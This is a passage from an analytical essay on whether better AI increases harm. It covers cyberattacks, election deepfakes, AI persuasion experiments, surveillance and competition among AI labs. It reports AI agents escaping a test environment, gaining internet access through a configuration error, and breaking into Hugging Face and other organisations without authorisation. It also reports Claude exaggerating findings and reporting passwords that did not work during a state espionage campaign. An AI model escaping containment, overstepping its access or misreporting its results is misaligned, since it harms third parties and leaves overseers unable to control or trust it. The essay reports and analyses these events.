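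Figures for 2026 are mixed:

- Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counts 2,122 victims on the gangs' websites in the first quarter. That is 12% below the record of the previous quarter but more than twice the number two years earlier.
- Arete, which investigates attacks and supplies data to insurers, found that the median demand in the same quarter was lower than in 2025 but the median payment was higher.
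- Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) reports that the average payment almost tripled in the second quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000.

The average payment Coveware reported rose because a few victims, including prominent law firms, paid very large sums to stop criminals publishing stolen files. The gang behind many of these thefts got in mainly by deceiving staff. Its success depended on its victims having embarrassing secrets, and doesn't seem to have come from better automated hacking.

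Ransom payments leave out most of the damage. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) survey puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, up 11% in a year. It also found that criminals encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50%. Sophos sells protection against ransomware, but its figures suggest that harm can grow even when ransom payments stay flat.

The US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted $1.1 billion of ransomware payments in 2023 and less in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). But the total losses from internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, and most of that was fraud. Fraud mainly requires persuading people, so AI could add a lot to these losses without becoming any better at hacking.

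Attackers have also become much quicker to use newly discovered flaws. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that they took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019 but five days in 2023. AI may shorten that time further, but most of the drop came before language models could have helped much.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the clearest public case of AI doing much of the work in a real attack. Hackers who Anthropic believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets.

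The hackers relied mostly on existing tools, so Claude seems to have contributed labour more than new skill. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders can't verify most of it.

Even so, the case suggests that Carlini and colleagues were too quick to assume that governments would gain little. A state can have excellent hackers but too few to attack 30 organisations at once. Florêncio and Herley's argument also applies less to spies than to thieves, because a government may pay for an attack that never earns any money.

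### Has harm followed capability?

So far, harm from cyberattacks has risen only weakly with AI capability. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, growing about ninefold between late 2024 and early 2026. Claimed ransomware attacks rose by half in 2025, but ransom payments barely changed. If a lack of skill were the main limit on ransomware, we would expect losses to have risen much more, unless criminals had hardly begun to use the models.

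That is possible, and nobody yet knows how long the delay is. Nearly all these figures describe attacks before April 2026, when the most capable models arrived. Criminals also need time to build AI into their operations, though probably less than a large company does, since they have no regulators or procurement departments to satisfy. A delay of a year or more would fit the data, but so would a small effect. Defenders have been using AI too, so failed attacks could have increased greatly while losses stayed steady.

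Carlini and colleagues' argument implies that cheap AI should bring more attacks on victims who were previously not worth the effort, so losses among small organisations would test it better than total losses. The argument will look weaker if ransomware payments keep coming mostly from large companies whose staff were tricked. It will look right if criminals start exploiting flaws in thousands of obscure programs, even if the average loss is small.

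### Restricting models or repairing systems

Keeping the best models away from attackers should help if they lack capability, but repairing vulnerable systems should help more if attacks succeed because so many systems are exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor favour repairing systems, which they call resilience, over restricting who can have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation.

They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, since a persuasive email could be used for marketing or for fraud. They would therefore put most of the effort into email filters, safer browsers, finding flaws before attackers do, and similar defenses. Restrictions could also do damage by denying defenders good tools and by leaving many companies dependent on the same few models, whose weaknesses they would all share.

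Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence is from software that searches for flaws automatically. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say such tools have been "superhuman" for years and that anyone can download them. The tools became mainly defensive because the people who run a system can examine it more thoroughly than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan also say nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI, since a bomb needs enriched uranium and AI has no equally scarce ingredient.

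This is a good argument against relying on restrictions for long, but it doesn't show that a short delay is useless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also accept that slow adoption doesn't hold attackers back, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

AI companies have since tried delaying release. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. Under Project Glasswing, these partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. Staged release combines the two policies, because the delay is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws. It won't do much about AI agents that break into systems without permission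 during a company's own tests.

How much time it gives them depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't withdraw them, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can do tasks about a third to a half as long.

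The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the 32-step simulation cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models was the first to finish the simulation, and DeepSeek's model did worse on it than a closed model seven months older. But an attacker who needs only a simple break-in may still prefer DeepSeek's model because of its price.

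Open models could take longer to catch up on the hardest work. British and American government institutes later tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It beat GLM-5.2 but came far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warns that open models may not match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made as quickly as they matched earlier progress. Although governments shouldn't rely on it, restrictions may therefore hold for more than seven months against the most difficult attacks.

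A few months help some defenders much more than others. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw and the supplier publishes a fix straight away. Each month, large companies install the fix on 20% of the machines that still need it, while small clinics install it on only 3%.

| Head start before attackers can use the flaw | Large companies' machines still exposed | Clinics' machines still exposed |
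|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 41% | 89% |
| 7 months | 21% | 81% |

A seven-month head start would protect most of the companies' machines but less than a fifth of the clinics'. With help installing fixes as fast as the companies do, the clinics could protect nearly four-fifths of theirs in the same time. Restriction therefore protects more machines when repair is faster. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and given Mandiant's five-day figure, they may not wait for a better model to exploit it.

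Herley's economics also supports repair because a defence can work without stopping every attack, as long as it makes attacks cost more than they earn. Closing half of a clinic's weaknesses may be enough to send a criminal elsewhere, and if most clinics do it, attacking clinics may become unprofitable. But Herley notes that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and defenders would again have to worry about every weakness. AI won't make attacks free, but it makes partial defences less reliable by bringing the cost of an attack closer to zero.

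The organisations that most need repairs are often the least able to pay for them. In the Sophos survey, only 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before criminals encrypted their data or tried to extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Among state and local governments, 72% paid the ransom, more than in any other sector. Kapoor and Narayanan want public money for testing the defences of schools, hospitals and small businesses, but they concede that governments have done little of this. They blame slow lawmaking and poor coordination between agencies, which better models would not fix.

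## Do propaganda and surveillance depend on better AI or on who wants them?

Propaganda works in four steps. Somebody makes a message, gets people to see it, persuades some of them to believe it, and changes what they do. AI has made messages much cheaper to produce, but this matters only if producing them was hard enough to hold propagandists back.

Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 making a misleading video and $20,000 showing it to a million people. If 5% of them pay attention, 2% of those believe it, and one in ten believers changes their vote, the campaign gains 100 votes at $300 each. If AI made the video free, the price would fall to $200 a vote, the lowest that cheaper production alone could bring it. If the video still cost $10,000 but twice as many people paid attention, the price would fall to $150.

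### The deepfakes of 2024

The best-known evidence that production wasn't the bottleneck is Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They counted a case as deceptive if whoever used the AI apparently meant people to believe something false. Half the cases were not deceptive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

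Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content for each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or photo editors. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes (simple edits and mislabelled footage) appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In India, somebody made an opposition leader seem to predict his rival's victory just by cutting out the word "not".

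Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that demand for propaganda matters more than its supply. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they don't much care about picture quality. People who believe otherwise are very hard to convince, with or without AI, so more fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

The database can only include fakes that somebody noticed, so it would miss the most convincing ones. Still, it seems unlikely that many effective deepfakes went unnoticed in 2024, given how many journalists were looking for them. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but at that price it would be expensive to make a different one for each of a thousand towns. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where both parties already reach most voters.

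*Generative Propaganda* (2025) agrees that deceptive deepfakes were less common than expected but disputes the reason. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or ruin their reputations. On this view, political and legal risks limit deceptive deepfakes, and someone who doesn't fear those risks, such as a foreign intelligence service, would be less restrained.

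### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Elections since then have involved far more AI. The Alan Turing Institute found that in 2025 people used it for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that was harder to debunk. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that researchers in Brazil counted at least 40 viral political fakes between February and June 2026, and that detection tools often missed them. Neither finding shows how many votes changed.

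The largest test so far was the US midterm election of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, that the press had reported as AI-made, or that its own staff recognised as such. It found 33 by May and 164 by September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By the last weekend before the vote it had found close to 300, with more than $187 million spent on promoting them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Spending in 2024 was about $50,000. These totals are probably too low, since no federal law requires a disclaimer.

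More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Ads showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11" and the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, but both men won. Strategists interviewed in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone. A programmer in Dallas remembered only that they were "so clearly fake".

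But we can't infer the ads' effect from the result. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and we couldn't detect a one-point effect in a race lost by six. Measuring the effect would have required showing the ads only in randomly chosen places. A small effect is still a reasonable guess, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found small effects across 59 randomised experiments on political ads, regardless of the message or sender.

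AI let campaigns make some ads they could not have afforded before. An ad maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) said that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000. But campaigns still had to pay for airtime, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Promoting each ad cost about $620,000 on average ($187 million divided by 300).

### How foreign fakes found an audience

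Foreign propagandists can't easily buy television time, so they depend even more on other people to spread their messages. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another. Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, estimated that about one in nine posts on six midterm races came from inauthentic accounts. But it attributed 99.8% of views on X to real users, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states*.

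A Russian operation did better in October. A new account with few followers posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate of wrongdoing, and 15 bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Researchers who follow this group say it typically films real actors and uses AI to change their faces. The large accounts seem to have mattered more than the AI, because bots alone rarely get that many views. Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to post their videos.

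AI can sometimes help with distribution too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The writing was good enough for editors to publish, so better text let the operatives reach readers they could not have reached from fake accounts. That is still very few articles, and most were about US-Iran relations rather than the election.

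Chatbots can also spread fakes themselves. In what appears to be the same Russian episode, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a video about Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People may trust a chatbot more than a stranger on X. But so far only 8% of American adults say they have used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Most political questions people ask chatbots are about facts, such as when the election is, rather than how to vote.

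Fakes can do harm without changing any votes. Once people know that AI can fabricate a video, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this danger is real. It grows as fakes become more realistic, even if nobody believes them.

### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that better AI matters comes from conversations, which the deepfake counts leave out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A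 control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them a tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
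|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

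AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

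As with forecasting, AI beat people by being faster, and there is no sign that it found kinds of argument that people can't. Its speed still matters, because nobody can limit how fast a propagandist's chatbot writes. The result also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but their prediction was specifically about getting people to act against their own interests, and changing your mind about a policy or giving away a few pence is a weak test of that.

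Their claim that opponents are very hard to convince looks more doubtful. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. But these conversations were about policy proposals rather than lies about a candidate, and opinions on most policies are less fixed than party loyalties.

### A voter who doesn't have to listen

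The participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid about £12 an hour for it, whereas a voter who gets a text from a campaign can delete it.

When almost nobody listens, a campaign can gain more by getting a few more people to listen than by being much more persuasive. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them reply and talk for as long as the participants did. If the AI shifts those people by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million is about 0.13 points. Human persuaders who achieve 7.3 points would shift the average by 0.07. But if the human persuaders could get 2% of voters to talk, they would shift it by 0.15, which is more than the AI did with 1%.

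But the campaign would have to pay the human persuaders. Twenty thousand conversations of 14 minutes take almost 4,700 hours, which would cost £56,000 even at £12 an hour. One-to-one persuasion has always been limited by the number of people willing to do it. AI removes that limit, because it can hold all of these conversations on the same evening for very little money.

Most of the effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had taken part five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign could reach people in the last week before a vote, when fading would matter less, but all its rivals would be competing for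 their attention then too.

Getting people's attention is a much smaller problem for whoever runs a chatbot that people already choose to talk to. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week. The owner, or a government with power over the owner, could tilt the chatbot's answers on one issue without having to find an audience, and could repeat the message as its effect faded. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Rulers who control television and the press also already have an audience.

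### Police cameras and protest in China

For surveillance, a government has to collect information, pick out what matters and act on it. The best study of how political demand and AI affect each other is about facial recognition, which picks out what matters in video.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared unrest in different parts of China with what local governments bought. According to ScienceBlog, it used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database that scans news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, its local government, often through the police, bought more facial recognition. Unrest was then lower in the places that bought more.

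Protests come in waves, so a police force that buys cameras at the peak will usually see fewer protests afterwards whether or not the cameras work. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, which affects how many people protest but not how many cameras the police own. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology. But officials who buy cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, and the database would then show a fall in unrest that didn't happen.

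The firms that won these contracts then developed more new software, for commercial customers as well as the government. Police contracts bring in money and may also give a firm huge numbers of faces to train on. A 2022 draft of *AI-tocracy* argues that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other if the technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's purchases also lead to advances in other uses. Facial recognition seems to have met both conditions.

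The rulers' wish for control came first, and it helped to produce better AI. But Chinese officials had wanted to prevent protests long before 2014 and could not buy the technology until it worked, so surveillance depended on both their demand and the AI's capability.

### Reading what governments already collect

Cameras deal with faces, but people communicate and plan mostly in words, which until recently somebody had to read. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million, but still couldn't follow everyone. Computers made it easy to store every message, but keyword searches miss jokes, code words and deliberate misspellings. A language model can interpret most of these.

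Suppose the 10 million people in a city each send 40 messages a day. If a police employee can read 5,000 messages a day, reading all 400 million would take 80,000 employees. Companies charge for the use of a small language model by the token, which is a piece of a word. If an average message is 50 tokens long and a million tokens cost ten cents, the model could read everything for $2,000 a day.

Suppose too that one message in 100,000 is about organising a protest, and that the model catches 99% of these but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 4,000 messages about organising a protest and 400,000 others. Eighty employees could read all of these in a day, so the government would need 80 readers instead of 80,000, even though about 99% of the flags are wrong.

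A careful government would use the 80 employees, but a careless one might save the money and question everyone the model flagged. That would hurt about a hundred innocent people for every organiser, which the government may not mind if it mainly wants people to be afraid. A secret police force that nobody can sue can tolerate unreliable AI, as can the criminals Carlini and colleagues describe.

There is still little public evidence of language models doing this work, and most of it concerns plans. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not verify this. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked for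 help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI can see only its own customers, so it would miss a police force that ran an open-weight model. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has yet shown whether language models reduce protest.

Police also have to act on what they learn. A model can find the organiser of a march, but officers still have to make the arrest. If rulers no longer needed loyal staff, that would be a further danger.

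### Where better AI adds harm

Better image generators probably add little to election lies, because simple editing already met most of the demand and the main difficulty is getting people's attention. Rules against paying influencers in secret, and quick action against the large accounts that spread fakes, should therefore do more good than limits on image quality. Scams are different, because a scammer can choose one victim and needs only that person to believe the fake. Kapoor and Narayanan left the four scams in the WIRED database out of their argument about politics, and they accept that more sophisticated videos could be more convincing in scams.

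AI adds more harm where the work used to take a great many people, such as arguing with voters one at a time or reading a whole city's messages. Few governments or campaigns could afford the staff to do this, even if they wanted to. But AI helps most when they already have the audience or the data. Even a very good chatbot does little for a campaign if nobody replies, and police can't use a model to read private messages they have no access to.

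Limits on what governments may collect and keep would therefore protect people no matter which AI models the police can get. These limits would matter more in democracies than they used to, because until now the cost of reading what was collected has protected people even where the law did not. But the governments that most want to watch their citizens are the least likely to accept them.

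## Do competition and politics restrain harm from AI or cause it?

Many critics of the AI industry think economic and political forces are the main source of danger from AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He meant that people mostly fear what companies will do to them with the technology. In a 2017 essay, he discussed a popular thought experiment in which a machine built to pick strawberries covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. He thought the machine was a lot like a company that pursues growth and ignores everything else.

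Daron Acemoglu complains that talk of AGI distracts people from what the powerful can already do with ordinary AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only under certain conditions, such as when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. They expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass unemployment.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, shares their interest in power but supposes that AGI does arrive. He thinks the pressing conflict would then be among people rather than between people and machines. In his worst case, which he presents as unlikely, a few companies and governments control most of the economy, no longer need workers, and let most of the population sink into poverty or die.

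### Why both companies release early

Competition can cause harm that nobody wants. Suppose two AI companies each have a new model that needs three more months of safety tests. If both wait, or both release now, each makes $5 billion in profit. If only one releases now, it makes $8 billion and the other makes $2 billion. Each untested release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each company $20 billion, because customers turn against the whole industry. Every early release therefore costs each company $2 billion on average. The table gives one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

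| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 0 |
| Company releases early | 6 | 1 |

A company makes $1 billion more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. So both release early and make $1 billion each, even though each would make $5 billion if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out what an accident would cost the public.

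If the law imposed a penalty that added $1.5 billion, on average, to a company's cost of releasing early, both companies would wait instead. Each would be $4 billion better off, and neither would pay the penalty.

More danger could have the same effect if the companies bore enough of the cost. With a 20% chance of an accident, each early release would cost both companies $4 billion on average. A company that released alone would then make $4 billion instead of $5 billion, so it would wait without any law or agreement.

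Companies that compete repeatedly can also restrain each other. Suppose each of two companies waits as long as the other does, but never waits again once the other has released early. Releasing early then gains a company $1 billion now but loses it $4 billion in every later round. Waiting is more profitable if the company values a dollar in the next round at more than 20 cents today. But this only works if each company can see what the other does and expects later rounds to matter. A company that thinks the first to automate AI research will stay ahead for good has much less reason to wait.

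### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the game well, because the old pledge committed Anthropic to waiting even if its rivals didn't, which is the worst position in the table.

OpenAI's behaviour since the summer fits less well, because it has held back work three times when no law or agreement with rivals required it to. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI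 had also shelved a model planned for release in October after internal safety tests.

These incidents may have raised OpenAI's own expected losses enough to make waiting worthwhile. In July, many of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of these organisations might sue OpenAI or switch to a competitor.

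But OpenAI had resumed training by 1 October. It said it had blocked internet access and fixed weaknesses that its agents found when they tried to break out. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI companies' safety, had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

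Companies also began to jointly call for a slower pace. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed one within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) lists four promises: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits.

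The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". In the game, a company that broke a promise like this would still make $6 billion. Audits could help a little by letting companies see whether their rivals are keeping their word, but they have hardly begun. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

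Progress doesn't seem to have slowed much in the autumn. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model learns its basic abilities from data. He said the company wanted better safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

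Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by delaying six weeks. This is evidence against a pure race, in which no company would give up that much unless its rivals promised to do the same. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, and investors didn't seem to punish it. Its shares rose by more than 10% that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before and other news may have affected them.

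Some of the pressure to slow down comes from employees, who made the case in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. AI companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so these researchers' views matter more than most employees'.

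Competition pushes companies to hurry, but it doesn't prevent short pauses when the danger to a company looks large enough. No leading company has yet paused long enough to fall behind its competitors.

### Asking for a law

Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want a law that makes everyone wait, and several now say they do. Amodei wants Congress to consider independent audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block dangerous models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

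David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that large companies can easily pay the fixed costs of compliance but small ones can't. A $5 million audit would hardly matter to Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public, but could ruin a start-up.

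Both motives may be present. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to delay its own training before any law required it. But Amodei supports tighter export controls on AI chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. Congress could address much of Sacks's objection by applying the costliest rules only to the most capable models, though small open-weight models also carry risks.

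Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay in September, there were still no new laws. Lawmakers have therefore not created the penalty that would end the dilemma, but they still might. According to The Business Times, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI have made legislation more likely.

### Governments in the race

The race Carvalho describes is mainly between countries. He argues that governments won't slow AI down because they fear falling behind foreign rivals, especially China, and because they badly need economic growth. Western countries have promised pensions and healthcare that they can't afford with slow growth and ageing populations. Cutting these benefits would be politically disastrous, so governments look to AI for the growth to pay for them.

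He expects governments to help fund AI companies, exempt them from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy, and protect their models from theft. The companies would become partners of the security services. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, they could buy power stations, chipmakers and the firms that use AI, until what he calls the AI complex owned much of the world economy.

AI companies could also exploit customers that depend on them. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $4 million a year with AI that costs $1 million. Once the firm has lost the staff and redesigned its work, the supplier could raise the price to nearly $4 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A country that controlled the best AI could similarly threaten to cut off other countries' artificial workers, much as a union threatens a strike.

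This danger depends on customers having no other supplier. Carvalho accepts that it would be smaller if AGI were cheap to build, which he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025. AISI's finding that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks also suggests a smaller danger. But Carvalho thinks a few companies might still dominate the services built on cheap models, as Google and Amazon came to dominate the internet.

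Competition protects customers from high prices and dependence on a single company, but it also gives companies a reason to cut safety tests. Carvalho mainly proposes a competition policy that limits how much of the economy any company controls. By itself, this would keep more companies in the race. Allowing only one company to build advanced AI would end the domestic race but concentrate power dangerously. It seems better to keep several competitors and require them all to follow the same safety rules.

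### When employers and rulers no longer need people

People also get much of their bargaining power from being useful. A feudal lord specialised in violence and relied on his peasants for food, so he had to keep them alive and usually owed them some protection. Carvalho argues that industrial economies depended even more on workers, who could strike or revolt, and that European elites gave up wealth and power partly to prevent this. If AI and robots did the work, the rich would lose that reason to pay for schools, healthcare or pensions.

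Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. If a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and this raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000, a 30% tax rate returns $150,000 to the government. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000, and one that cared only about revenue would stop funding the school.

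*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence could weaken. Someone without wages has little to spend, so companies have less reason to make what that person wants. Companies that profit from AI could lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem natural. People could gradually lose control without anyone plotting against them, because each step might look sensible to whoever takes it.

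Drago and Laine focus more on the few people who would gain from this. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even to company owners, because an owner who overruled the AI too often might lose to a competitor who didn't. Competition could therefore speed up the loss of human influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts omit conflict. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each loss of human influence causes further losses, and people hardly resist. Jedlička expects people to see what is happening and organise against it, perhaps long before AI can replace them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Fear of AGI could similarly cause upheaval before AGI exists.

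Public opposition to data centres and concern about AI in the midterm elections support Jedlička's argument. But people are resisting while employers and governments still need them. The same protests might achieve much less once a strike no longer stops anything. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if it produces lasting laws and institutions before then.

### What oil states can tell us

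Drago and Laine compare AGI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to exploit, a few companies or governments tend to control them, and both can bring in money without most people's help. Drago and Laine argue that many rentier states, which are countries that live mainly off such income, neglect their citizens. This neglect is one form of what economists call the resource curse.

Their evidence includes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

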